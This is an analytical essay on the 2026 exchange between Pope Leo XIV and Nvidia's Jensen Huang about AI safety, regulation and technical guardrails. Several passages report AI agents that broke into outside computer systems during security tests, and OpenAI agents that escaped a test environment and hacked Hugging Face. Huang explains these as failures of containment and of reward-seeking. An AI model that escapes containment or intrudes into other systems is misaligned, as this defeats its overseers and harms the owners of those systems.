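# Jensen Huang's Reply to Pope Leo XIV on AI Safety

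## What the pope and Nvidia's chief executive said

In the autumn of 2026 Pope Leo XIV, the head of the Catholic Church, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, disagreed in public about how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe. At a press conference aboard his plane on 28 September, the pope told reporters that they should take experts' fears about AI seriously, and that the head of Nvidia was offering safety software while opposing limits and government regulation. Huang answered on 14 October in an interview with the business magazine Fortune. He praised the pope's questions, defended his company's record and said that "we all care about the same thing." Kahn (2026) reported the interview the same day in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang responds to Pope Leo's AI safety criticism*. Leo gave only one answer on the subject, in a press conference that covered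 half a dozen topics, and Huang replied in a few sentences of an interview that also covered other matters.

### The two men

Leo is the first pope from the United States. Within days of his election in May 2025, he named AI as one of the biggest challenges to humanity, according to the Associated Press (AP) report *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (ABC News, 2026). A year later he devoted his first encyclical, a formal papal teaching letter titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, to the subject. Unusually, he launched it in person, alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. The pope cannot make law for these companies, but he can teach and persuade, and he can address more than a billion Catholics.

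Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and was its chief executive throughout the exchange. The company designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. AI developers buy or rent huge numbers of them to train and run their models. Rules that slowed AI development or restricted who may buy advanced chips would directly affect Nvidia's sales, so Huang has a commercial stake in the argument about regulation. He also has practical influence over safety, because software that Nvidia releases can reach a large part of the industry at once.

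Politicians listen to Huang too. *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, listed him among the executives due to meet President Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the White House on 29 September, the day after the pope's remarks. Johnson said the aim was to find a balance between innovation and oversight.

### Two meanings of "guardrails"

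Nvidia's safety software is for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into real outside computer systems during security tests. One precaution against such break-ins is containment, which means running an agent in a closed computing environment that restricts which files, networks and passwords it can reach.

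Containment is an example of a technical guardrail, a software limit on what an AI system may do. Whoever builds or runs the system sets the limit and can usually loosen it or switch it off. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because whoever downloads one also decides which guardrails to put around it. A public limit is a binding rule on AI that a government or an international body makes and enforces, and it applies even to companies that would rather not comply. A law does not stop a program from running, however, and a company may well need technical guardrails to obey one.

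Containment and regulation are compatible, but a person can favour one and oppose the other without contradiction. An engineer might think that good containment makes regulation unnecessary, while a regulator might want a law that requires containment.

Press reports on the exchange blur this distinction by using "guardrails" for both things. Reuters began its report by saying that Leo had criticised technology chiefs who wanted no guardrails on AI, where the word can only mean rules or limits in general. A few paragraphs later, it said Huang had announced a way to insert guardrails into AI models, where the word means software. A reader who took the word in the same sense both times would conclude that Huang was selling something he opposed. Euronews used it for rules between countries in the headline *Pope Leo XIV calls for additional international AI safety guardrails* (2026). OSV News,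 a Catholic news agency, wrote that AI development needs "ethical guardrails", which could cover either sense.

In the English remarks that reporters recorded, Leo was more careful, using "guardrails" for what Nvidia had announced and "limits" and "regulation" for what he said Huang opposed.

### Trump's "hoax" and the days before the flight

In the week before the pope's remarks, US President Donald Trump called fears about the dangers of AI to humanity a "hoax" in a speech to the UN General Assembly, according to The Straits Times. *'I don't think that that is fake news'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he also attacked AI safety warnings in a string of posts on Truth Social, his own social network. He had described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy" by his political opponents, and he often warned that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

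A White House official told the news site Axios, in a comment relayed by Constantin, that by "hoax" Trump meant Democrats were using concerns about AI to score points before the midterm elections. Under this milder interpretation, the fears could still have some foundation. That is difficult to reconcile with the UN speech as Reuters reported it, in which Trump called the fears themselves a hoax. An anonymous official's later explanation is also weaker evidence of what Trump meant than the speech.

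Some of the warnings came from inside the industry. Earlier in September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, as OSV News reported in The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026). Extinction is one form of existential risk from AI, which also includes a permanent loss of human control over the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Anthropic was one of several large AI companies that had called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up.

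The same week as the UN speech, Trump hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington. Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control." Trump dismissed calls for regulation, although the two leaders agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security, ABC News reported. A few days later, the pope was asked about the two countries.

In a CBS News interview in September, before the pope's criticism, Huang agreed with Trump that people were exaggerating the safety concerns about AI. Kahn's article dates the interview to October, the month of Huang's reply to the pope, which would make his agreement with Trump look like a retort. That date cannot be right, because Reuters had already mentioned the interview on 28 September and placed it in that month.

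On 28 September Nvidia launched its safety platform for agents, software meant to stop them from breaking out of containment. Leo read about the announcement that day.

### The press conference of 28 September

Leo flew back to Rome from Metz that evening after a four-day visit to France that also took him to Paris, Saint-Denis and Lourdes. Dulle (2026), in *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, reported on the press conference for the Jesuit magazine America. More than 80 journalists were on board, and Leo took their questions for 23 minutes. They also asked him about sexual abuse by clergy, the housing crisis in Spain, the rise of the far right in Europe and a new French law on assisted dying.

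The pope spoke English, at least to begin with. The Holy See's *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026), the official Italian text of the press conference, records him telling journalists that he would start in English. The Italian wording is therefore a translation. AP, Reuters and OSV News all quoted his answer on AI in English, with only minor differences, and their quotations are the best guide to his wording.

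A journalist asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks to humanity. According to the OSV News account in The Tablet, the journalist also asked whether he was worried that AI could wipe humanity out. The pope named neither country in his reply. He began by saying, "am I in panic mode? No, I'm not. I sleep at night." He went on to say that "the concerns raised by many of the experts" in AI "should be taken seriously."

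Leo then said, in the phrase that made the headlines, that he did not think these concerns were "fake news, as some have said," spread for "financial or some other kind of benefit." Reuters read this as an apparent rebuke of Trump. The timing makes that reading likely, but Leo named nobody, and Trump's word was "hoax." The second half of the sentence, which Reuters left out, shows that Leo was defending the experts' good faith against the claim that people warn about AI in order to gain by it. He did not endorse any of their estimates or give a probability himself. His sentence also does not fully answer the explanation the White House gave Axios, which accused Democratic politicians, not AI researchers, of exploiting the issue.

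The pope then told the journalists he had just read that Nvidia's head "claims that he has found some way of inserting into AI certain guardrails." He added that this man was "the same one" who says that there should be "no limits placed and no government regulation."

Leo made two claims about Huang. The first, that Huang had announced a new safety measure, is correct but loosely worded. Nvidia's platform is software for controlling agents, whereas "inserting into AI" suggests a change to the models themselves. The second, that Huang wants no limits and no regulation at all, is a strong claim, and Leo gave no source for it. The CBS interview, which Reuters mentioned directly after the pope's words, does not establish it, because a person can believe that fears about AI go too far and still accept some regulation. Supporting the claim would require statements by Huang about rules, not only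 about risks.

Reporters also changed the remark slightly. Reuters wrote that Leo had criticised technology chief executives, although the sentence it quoted is about one man. AP wrote that he had noted the company's past resistance to outside regulation, while the quoted words are about its head. According to Kahn, the pope was sceptical of the Nvidia announcement *because* Huang opposed regulation. Leo's "however" does suggest some such doubt, but he did not explain the connection, and the words that reporters quoted include no prediction about whether the software would work. His point could have been about Huang's sincerity or about policy, and each calls for a different reply. He may have meant that a man who rejects public limits is not a credible source of safety measures. He may equally have meant that technical guardrails, however good, are no substitute for public limits.

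Leo said, "This is a problem," and thought that people needed to "sit down and talk about" it. The reports leave unclear what "this" refers to. OSV News placed the sentence directly after the remark about Huang, which would make the problem the gap between offering guardrails and refusing regulation. AP placed it directly after the journalist's question, which would make the problem catastrophic risk in general. Leo wanted political leaders, AI leaders, social organisations and associations to join the discussion and consider "what is happening already and what could be down the road," as ABC News quoted him. He thought that saying "Oh it's not going to happen" was "probably not the most responsible way to go about that."

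He said that the Vatican had set up its own commission on AI, and that people from many fields had been in touch since the encyclical came out. The purpose of this dialogue and study, he said, was to make sure that AI never reaches a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation." The last few words, which The Straits Times did not carry, suggest that he had more than extinction in mind. He may also have meant a future in which people survive but no longer decide what happens, which is also considered an existential risk, but his remark was too brief to be certain.

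In the English remarks that the three agencies quoted, the pope proposed no particular law, treaty or regulator. His answer on the plane was milder than his encyclical, which, according to AP, called for robust regulation of AI and a slowdown of the technology. Apart from the sentence about Huang, someone with no settled view on regulation could accept most of the answer.

### Huang's reply of 14 October

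Sixteen days later, Fortune asked Huang about the pope's remarks. Huang began, "He's asking all the right questions and he's thinking about all the right issues." This was a real concession, since Huang had recently agreed with Trump that the fears were exaggerated and could have repeated that view. But it commits him to little, because he could think the pope's questions are right and still disagree with the pope's answers.

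Directly after the compliment, Kahn's article quotes Huang as saying, "I'm looking forward to seeing them." It is unclear what "them" refers to, since the word does not fit the pope and Huang mentions no other people in the quoted words. He may have been answering something the article omits. The quote is not evidence that Huang and the Vatican had planned a meeting.

Huang was vague about the criticism itself. "I'm not exactly sure what was intended," he said, before turning to "the facts." In his view, few were doing as much as Nvidia to advance AI safety in a way that helps the whole industry. Some uncertainty was reasonable, since the pope's remark can be read as a complaint about sincerity or about policy. Kahn's article does not give the wording of the question, so Huang may have heard only a summary of the remark. Still, Leo's statement that Huang opposes government regulation needs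 no interpretation.

To support his claim about Nvidia's record, Huang pointed to the company's open-source safety technology, which outsiders can inspect and use, and to its work on audit, governance and standards-setting. He also mentioned a framework that Kahn described, without further detail, as one for improving the quality of companies. "We are doing as much as we can," Huang said, and he predicted that the work would "dramatically help." He did not compare Nvidia with other companies, so his claim that few of them do as much rests on his word. Publishing safety tools is still a contribution, whatever Huang thinks about legislation.

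The parts of Huang's answer about audits and standards come closest to the pope's subject. Both can be voluntary or required by law, and a government can later make a voluntary technical standard compulsory. Huang did not say whether he meant voluntary or compulsory measures.

"We can always talk about hypothetical incidents that have not happened," Huang told Fortune, but engineers should develop technology and methods to deal with the incidents that have. He argued that Nvidia's tools would have helped in those. He repeatedly distinguishes actual harm, which has occurred or is plainly occurring, from hypothetical harm, which people only predict. The argument has some force as advice to engineers. A real break-in leaves a record of what the agent did and which barrier failed, and an engineer can test a repair against that record, which isn't possible for a disaster that has never happened.

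Leo had asked leaders to look at both present events and what might come later. Huang's programme covers only the first and leaves out the part they disagree about. Huang treated the hypothetical incidents as a subject for discussion, which is what Leo had requested, and did not say they were impossible.

In a less friendly remark from the same interview, which Fortune reported in a separate article, Huang said that AI "doomers," people who expect the technology to end in catastrophe, should stop working on it. Leo had asked the world to take worried experts seriously, and some of those experts, including Hubinger, work at companies that build AI. Huang's advice can be read as a demand for consistency, since it is odd to help build something that one thinks may kill everyone. But if they followed it, the labs would lose many of the people most concerned about the danger.

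Huang closed by claiming common ground. "We all care about the same thing," he said, describing an optimistic future in which AI has a great positive effect on society and its makers act with "great responsibility, safety, and accountability." Nothing in the pope's answer on the plane conflicts with that aim. The two men's disagreement over regulation is largely about whether it is enough for AI companies to answer to their customers and auditors, or whether they should also answer to courts and regulators.

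Huang did not directly answer the pope's claim that he wanted no limits and no government regulation. In the remarks that Fortune published on the pope's criticism, he did not deny the claim or name any rules he supports, nor did he agree and explain why such rules would do harm. His silence does not prove the claim, because a magazine prints only part of an interview and people often ignore criticism they consider unfair. But his reply cannot settle whether Leo described him correctly, so the evidence has to come from what Huang has said about AI rules on other occasions.

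## Pope Leo's case for public limits on AI

Leo had already made his case for regulation in *Magnifica Humanitas* and did not repeat it on the plane. He developed it in speeches to legislators, scientists and AI researchers between May and October 2026. In those speeches he often cites the encyclical by paragraph number, which shows which passages he thinks support each part of the case.

Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII responded to industrialisation. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, the address he gave at the letter's launch on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) recalled that Leo XIII had looked at factory workers, uprooted families and new kinds of poverty, and had understood that the Church could not keep its distance. Leo XIV thought AI was a change of similar size, perhaps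 with greater consequences. The comparison partly explains why a pope might comment on software, since Leo XIII could judge what factories did to families without knowing how to build a loom.

### Responsibility and regulation

People make AI, so they are responsible for what becomes of it. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on 30 October, said that the technology's future is still open and depends on human choices. He cited paragraphs 97 and 104 of the encyclical for the duty to guide AI's applications, change them and, when necessary, refuse them. An engineer can often make a product safer, but refusal goes furthest because it means deciding that nobody should offer an application, however well it works.

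Leo assigns this responsibility to many parties. In May he said that a good future would take designers and the people their systems affect, rich countries and poor ones, "power centres and peripheries." AI companies are one party among several. Leo XIV (2026), in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, a speech of 24 September, argued that they cannot decide for everyone else because every technology reflects some view of the human person and of society, whether or not its makers state it. For example, the designers of software that decides which patients a hospital sees first have to choose whether it should save the most lives, the most years of life or the most money, and they cannot make that choice through engineering skill. Leo concluded that responsibility must grow along with technical power, and he pointed to paragraph 173 for the duty to govern that power wisely.

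He described the laws he wants in an address to Catholic legislators on 21 August (Holy See, 2026). He told them their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely." He said good legislation encourages scientific creativity while safeguarding fundamental rights. It protects users from exploitation, preserves their privacy, makes the use of new technologies transparent and ensures that they strengthen democratic institutions. He then quoted the encyclical's list of requirements, which begins with "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and ends with a political system that does not abdicate its responsibility.

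Of these, independent oversight is the one companies are least able to provide themselves. A company can write a safety policy, hire auditors and publish their findings, but it also picks the auditors and can drop the policy. Oversight is independent only if the company can do neither. In October Leo added that shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability should cover decisions about developing AI as well as using it, so that others can examine those decisions, contest them and obtain a remedy for harm. His programme is moderate in tone, but it would subject a frontier lab to oversight before the lab had a product to sell.

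### What he meant by "disarmed"

The encyclical's best-known demand, in paragraph 110, is that AI must be "disarmed." Leo told his audience on 25 May that he had chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He explained that disarming AI means freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death."

He took the image from nuclear disarmament, which the Church has long supported on the principle that any great technical power needs moral judgement and "public control." The analogy has limits. A state can disarm by destroying warheads, which inspectors can count, but nobody can remove the dangerous part of a language model in the same way, because the abilities that help a programmer find a flaw in a system also help an attacker. Leo's conclusion allows for this. He compared AI with nuclear energy, which should serve everyone, and did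 not call for abolishing AI. He told his listeners not to fear it, and said that disarming was not enough: "We must build."

In October he used the word more narrowly, saying that AI must be disarmed so that people keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Diplomats could write that ban into a treaty, but not freedom from the logic of domination, which is a moral aim that many different laws might serve.

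Leo said the encyclical came from listening to scientists and engineers who worked "with sincere enthusiasm" on technologies that could relieve immense suffering, to politicians and officials who had sought just rules, and to parents and teachers worried about the young. He said he had also heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons that people can hardly govern, and had heard of algorithms that deny people healthcare, jobs and security based on prejudiced data.

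Mares's OSV News report, *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’*, included the troubling voices among the pope's conversations with industry leaders. In the official text, Leo did not go that far. He mentioned the voices separately from the scientists and engineers and did not say who they were. Their warning would be insider testimony if they built such weapons, but his words do not establish that they did.

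One industry figure, Christopher Olah of Anthropic, spoke at the launch, and Leo thanked him for accepting the Vatican's invitation. The invitation followed years of contact between the Church and technology companies. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, an article from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, traces that contact back nearly a decade to the Minerva Dialogues, in which church leaders met executives from Silicon Valley firms including Google and LinkedIn. Olah praised the pope's willingness to engage directly with the industry and acknowledged that computer scientists alone cannot determine the ethical boundaries of AI.

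That admission helps Leo's case because it comes from a co-founder of a frontier lab. But Olah was not a neutral witness. Anthropic later joined the calls for slower development, and a company that wants to be known for caution benefits from appearing beside a pope. Leo accepted what he called Olah's "invitation to walk together," and a sceptic could fairly ask whether he had moved too close to one of the companies he wants others to oversee. However, he agreed only to a conversation, and his address does not exempt Anthropic from the oversight he asks for.

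### Slowdown and pause

A slowdown reduces the speed of AI development, a pause stops some of it temporarily, and a ban on one use can leave development unaffected. Leo clearly calls for a ban on autonomous weapons, but his position on the pace of development is less clear.

According to AP, Pope Leo's encyclical called for a slowdown of AI. In *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, published by America on 16 September, Wysocki (2026) noted that the pope had been talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium." He therefore did not borrow the idea from the AI executives who called for a slowdown that month, though they may have influenced him earlier, since he had listened to people in the industry before he wrote the encyclical.

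*Experts*, an OSV News report of 23 September (Christian, 2026), cited two Catholic AI experts who thought that the executives' appeals were worth heeding and that the Church was already helping to shape the discussion. Five days later, when asked about catastrophic risk on the plane, Leo proposed talks rather than a pause.

On 30 October, Leo spoke to scientists at a meeting that the Future of Life Institute had helped to arrange. In 2023 the institute, a non-profit, had organised a widely signed open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Leo offered the scientists five considerations, none of which was a pause. He came closest to suggesting one when he said that people who see AI only as a race to win risk looking at the finishing line and forgetting those left behind. He added that a reliable system which serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily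 powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

Developers who accepted that ranking would have a reason to hold back a powerful model until they could predict its behaviour. This argument for slowing down at a particular point fits what Leo told the legislators in August about guiding innovation without hindering it. It leaves open who would order the delay, which systems it would cover and what would end it, so it does not amount to a policy. By the end of October Leo had publicly favoured a slower pace, but he did not ask for a general halt in his answer on the plane or his advice to the scientists.

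### The address to AI scientists

On 30 October the pope met researchers who study the dangers he had mentioned on the plane. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute organised the meeting, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Participants included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute; and members of the Vatican's commission on AI.

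Leo told them that some decisions must never pass to machines, and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight," citing paragraphs 198 to 200. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would not meet that standard. The officer would need the power to stop the action and enough information to judge it, and would have to answer for the result. Leo also recalled that Pope Francis had told the leaders of the G7 countries in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

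The published versions of the address differ on one example. In the English version quoted by Catholic Culture, Leo warned that a person "placed on a target list" may become a mere data point. The official Italian version refers instead to a list of suspects. The first phrase suggests a military strike and the second suggests police work, so a reader of only one version could miss part of what he meant. His general rule covers both cases, since it applies to freedom as well as to life.

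Leo ended by saying that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI but lack the institutions to put them into practice, especially effective international ones. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) led with this as the "most urgent" challenge, but in the official Italian Leo called it *perhaps* the most urgent. He cited paragraph 64 for the idea of a global common good that such institutions would protect.

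This shifts the argument from ethics to enforcement. If Leo is right that the principles are mostly known, a company cannot answer him by adopting better ones. Most AI companies would agree that their systems should be safe and fair, and further statements of principle would require little of them. Enforcement is harder because governments have to agree to create and fund an institution with the legal power to inspect companies and order changes.

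He also argued against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, the status that allows an entity to own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. He warned that such proposals risk obscuring human responsibility and "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity." For example, if an AI agent emptied a customer's bank account by mistake and were the legally responsible party, the customer might have to sue a program with no money of its own instead of the bank that deployed it or the company that built it.

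One reply to Leo's warning is that companies are legal persons too, and courts deal with them every day. A legislature could require every AI system with legal personhood to carry insurance, which might solve the problem of compensating victims. Leo's warning is strongest on prevention, where insurance would do less, because an insured program would shield the people who design and deploy it from some of the consequences of carelessness.

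In the same passage, Leo quoted and relied on his claim in paragraph 99 that AI systems have no experiences or bodies, do not feel joy or pain, and do not know love or responsibility from within. Philosophers dispute whether machines could ever have experiences, and a reader who thinks they could will want an argument for this claim. The argument about accountability does not depend on it, because even if a machine could suffer, its owner might still use the machine's legal status to escape blame.

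### How far the encyclical is about extinction

When Leo introduced his encyclical on 25 May, he warned of weapons that escape human control, unjust algorithms, and decisions that shut out people who have no voice in them. He did not raise the possibility of human extinction, which a journalist on the papal plane asked him about four months later. A message sent in his name in July and published by the Holy See (2026) also cited the "loss of human agency in critical areas" as a reason for the encyclical.

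In a speech on 24 September, four days before the flight, Pope Leo tied each danger he named to the encyclical. His list, which did not include human extinction, covered surveillance, manipulation and discrimination (paragraphs 103 and 150), cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons (183 and 197), and AI's use of energy and water (101).

Leo did not include extinction among his reasons for writing the encyclical or the dangers he drew from it, though he chose these passages from a long letter that may discuss it elsewhere. The nearest themes are ungovernable weapons and the loss of human agency, which concern control over particular systems and decisions rather than humanity's whole future. On the plane, Leo went further than he had in May by speaking of an AI that might destroy humanity or remove it from the conversation.

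The journalist raised extinction in a question, and Leo did not make it a theme afterwards. He did not include it among his five considerations on 30 October, although Russell and Tegmark have both publicly warned of it. Most of his case would therefore hold even if the extinction forecasts were baseless, because biased algorithms and autonomous weapons would still need rules.

### The argument and the objections to it

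Across his speeches and the encyclical, Leo argues that public authorities must act on AI, internationally where possible, because AI affects everyone, those who profit from it cannot be its only judges, and credible experts report grave danger.

**AI affects everyone.** Leo's evidence is that AI already influences decisions about healthcare, work and security, including decisions about people who never chose to use it. Governments regulate electricity, medicines and cars largely because a faulty product can hurt people who did not buy it, and someone refused treatment by a hospital's algorithm is in a similar position. A critic could object that electricity and the internet also affect everyone, yet engineers developed both without asking the public to approve each step. The comparison with these products supports rules on how organisations use AI better than rules on how laboratories develop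 it. Leo needs the further claim that some dangers arise before anyone puts a system to use to justify limits on development.

**Those who profit from AI cannot be its only judges.** Leo applies the old principle that nobody should be a judge in their own case, without accusing developers of bad faith. A sincere engineer can still underestimate a risk when admitting it would delay a product. The best objection is that AI companies understand their systems better than any ministry does, and a regulator who does not understand a technology may ban the wrong thing or come to depend on the companies for advice. The Church is in an even weaker position to judge, as Leo conceded in May: "We do not possess technical answers." He added that the Church did not want to displace those who have expertise.

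The concession does little to weaken Leo's case, because he claims that developers should not judge *alone*. Courts hear medical experts in negligence cases but do not let the accused surgeon decide the verdict. For the same reason, a regulator needs its own experts, with enough pay and access to challenge the companies. Leo asks for independent oversight but does not discuss how governments would recruit and keep these experts, so the objection still largely holds on that practical question.

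**Credible experts report grave danger.** Leo's lack of technical competence hurts his case more here. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and because he cannot check their work, he has to decide whom to believe. His contacts are not a random sample of experts. The institute that helped organise the October meeting exists partly to warn about AI. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reported that the institute's chairman afterwards praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership." A critic could say that worried scientists had found a sympathetic pope and that the two sides were now vouching for each other.

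Leo can reply that he asks only for the warnings to be taken seriously, which does not require knowing which experts are right. A city council that hears credible engineers disagree about a bridge has good reason to order an inspection, even if it cannot follow their calculations. Many of his examples also do not depend on disputed forecasts about superhuman AI. For instance, an algorithm trained on prejudiced data can treat people unfairly. But a warning that justifies an inspection may not justify closing the bridge, because a more burdensome measure needs more evidence. Leo has not said how much evidence a slowdown would require.

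**Leo says public authorities must act, internationally where possible.** Critics most often complain that papal statements of this kind are vague, and they are partly right. Leo calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but otherwise he mostly describes what institutions should achieve: shared standards, independent oversight, accountability and remedies. He does not specify which models would need a licence, who would inspect them or what the penalties would be, so a government could pass a weak law and say it had done what he asked.

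Leo defends his approach by leaving technical rules to legislators. He told them in August that setting policies for the administration of technology was their responsibility, and a pope who drafted such rules would invite criticism that he was out of his depth. Still, his requirements do exclude some approaches. A voluntary standard that a company writes for itself and can abandon at will does not provide independent oversight, even if the standard is excellent.

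The international part of Leo's case is harder. If one country slows its companies down, less careful rivals abroad may overtake them, which is the worry behind Trump's warnings about China. Common rules would remove that fear, so Leo has good reason to want international institutions. But he says the world lacks effective ones. Governments may need years to build them, and he gives little guidance on what a single country should do in the meantime.

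Slower AI progress also harms people. On 24 September Leo said that AI may lead to advances in medicine, better diagnosis and stronger food and energy systems. If it does, slower progress will mean that some people die of diseases that faster research would have cured in time. These people are easy to overlook because nobody can identify who an earlier discovery would have saved. Leo says he has heard "the silence of those who have no voice", and he should consider these people too.

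Part of his answer is that faster discovery alone does not get a cure to those who need it. In October he quoted paragraph 161, where he writes that justice now also depends on access to the benefits of innovation, including care and knowledge. A drug that AI discovers a year early does nothing for a patient who cannot afford it. Rules can also be selective. A ban on autonomous weapons delays no cancer research, and a requirement to test a hospital's algorithm for bias may save patients. But a general slowdown of the most capable models would hold back both good and harmful uses, because the same model may help a biologist and a criminal. Leo's case is therefore stronger for independent oversight and limits on particular uses than for slowing AI as a whole.

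## Jensen Huang's case for safety through engineering

Huang mainly trusts engineers to make AI safe, whereas Leo wants outsiders to oversee the companies that build it. In interviews and public appearances between July and October 2026, Huang argued that engineers make a technology safe by building it, testing it and repairing what fails, and that frightening predictions hinder them. He made most of these statements before the pope criticised him, so they are not replies to the Vatican. He explained his reasoning most fully in September, in a long conversation with Ezra Klein, who hosts a podcast for The New York Times.

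### From Fort Worth to London

In July Huang attended the opening of a new phase of a factory in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese company Wistron makes AI systems for Nvidia. There he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity and the forecast that it would destroy half of American jobs were both "complete nonsense." He saw a greater danger in scaring workers and companies away from using AI. He also asked policymakers not to restrict the technology over scenarios that had not happened.

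On 2 September he took that message to G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Onstage with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, he asked governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm," as Hong reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (2026). He told the ministers that "the single worst outcome" for a country was to be left behind, and that fearful talk could bring it about, according to Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders to Hop on Trump’s Anti-Regulation*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also urged the ministers to adopt AI but saw more value in fear. "Worry is how we anticipate problems," he said, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*.

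Eight days later, at a Goldman Sachs conference, Huang said there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was "getting ready to launch some products." His remark concerned only cybersecurity, though Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) presented it as a dismissal of AI fears in general.

Huang took a phone call from Trump onstage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September and let the audience hear it. Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax, and Huang replied that Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Huang also praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over those dangers, and said that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He believed the panic had created a false choice between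 fast innovation and safety. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, noted that Huang did not use the word "hoax" himself but said that the apocalyptic predictions had no grounding in science.

Huang spoke the next day at Dreamforce, a conference that the software company Salesforce holds in San Francisco. CBS News released part of an interview with him on 18 September and scheduled the full interview for two days later. In it he said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate but thought that "scaring people is unnecessary." The Klein interview came out on 23 September.

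By 14 October, Huang was in London on a European tour. He told Fortune that AI was "completely in our control" and that he was willing to accept "no incidents of cybersecurity" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*). *Mr. Huang goes to Washington* (Giridharadas, 2026) describes him defending himself at a Senate hearing on 3 December against a different charge, that his personal recklessness had endangered the nation.

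### The argument at full strength

Huang told Klein that AI is code and numbers running on a computer, according to *黄仁勋最新访谈：美国真正该担心的，不是中国模型更强*, a detailed Chinese account of the interview (冷眸, 2026). He described an agent as software that plans steps towards an objective. He disliked hearing agents called relentless because, he said, persistence takes willpower, and an AI runs only on electricity. Developers now speak of "spawning" and "killing" agents, but programmers were using those words for ordinary computer processes decades ago, without mistaking the processes for people. People write the software, give it an objective and decide what it may connect to, so Huang concludes that they can control it.

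When software fails, engineers can find the cause, correct it and test the correction. Klein raised the case of OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Dina reported in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026) that Huang saw two engineering problems in it. One was containment, since testers need to isolate agents properly. The other was alignment, by which he meant ruling out in advance the methods that an agent must not use. He argued that an agent with an incompletely defined goal will take the most direct route to its reward, so nobody needs to suppose that it has become conscious.

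Huang also argues that progress in AI supplies the tools for making it safe, as he did in 2023, when some people wanted to pause the technology. "Safety requires technology," he said in an interview reported in Goldman Sachs' *Nvidia CEO Huang urges faster AI development to make it safer*. He gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT's answers more accurate and appropriate. A general halt to AI research a few years earlier would have stopped that work too. According to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, Huang told Klein that unsafe technology is not advanced, because safety and evaluation are part of progress.

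Huang thinks AI labs should divide their effort as a chip company does. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification, which means checking that a design works, and 20 per cent into the design itself. Most labs put 80 per cent into making their models more capable. Huang expects that balance to flip and thinks the computing power labs use for evaluation could grow tenfold. Chip companies have good reason to test heavily, because nobody can rewire a chip after it leaves the factory. In 1994 a division error in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million.

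Huang also argues that fear of AI does harm. His favourite example is a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, that computers would soon read scans better than radiologists. Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, but Huang says that demand for them has since grown. If medical schools had listened to Hinton, patients might now be waiting longer for a diagnosis. Huang worries that young people who expect AI to take every job will see no point in going to college. "Those predictions are hurtful," he told Klein, as Scribner reported in *Enough predictions* (2026). He also dismissed Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing societal collapse. Hinton has called such estimates a "wild guess."

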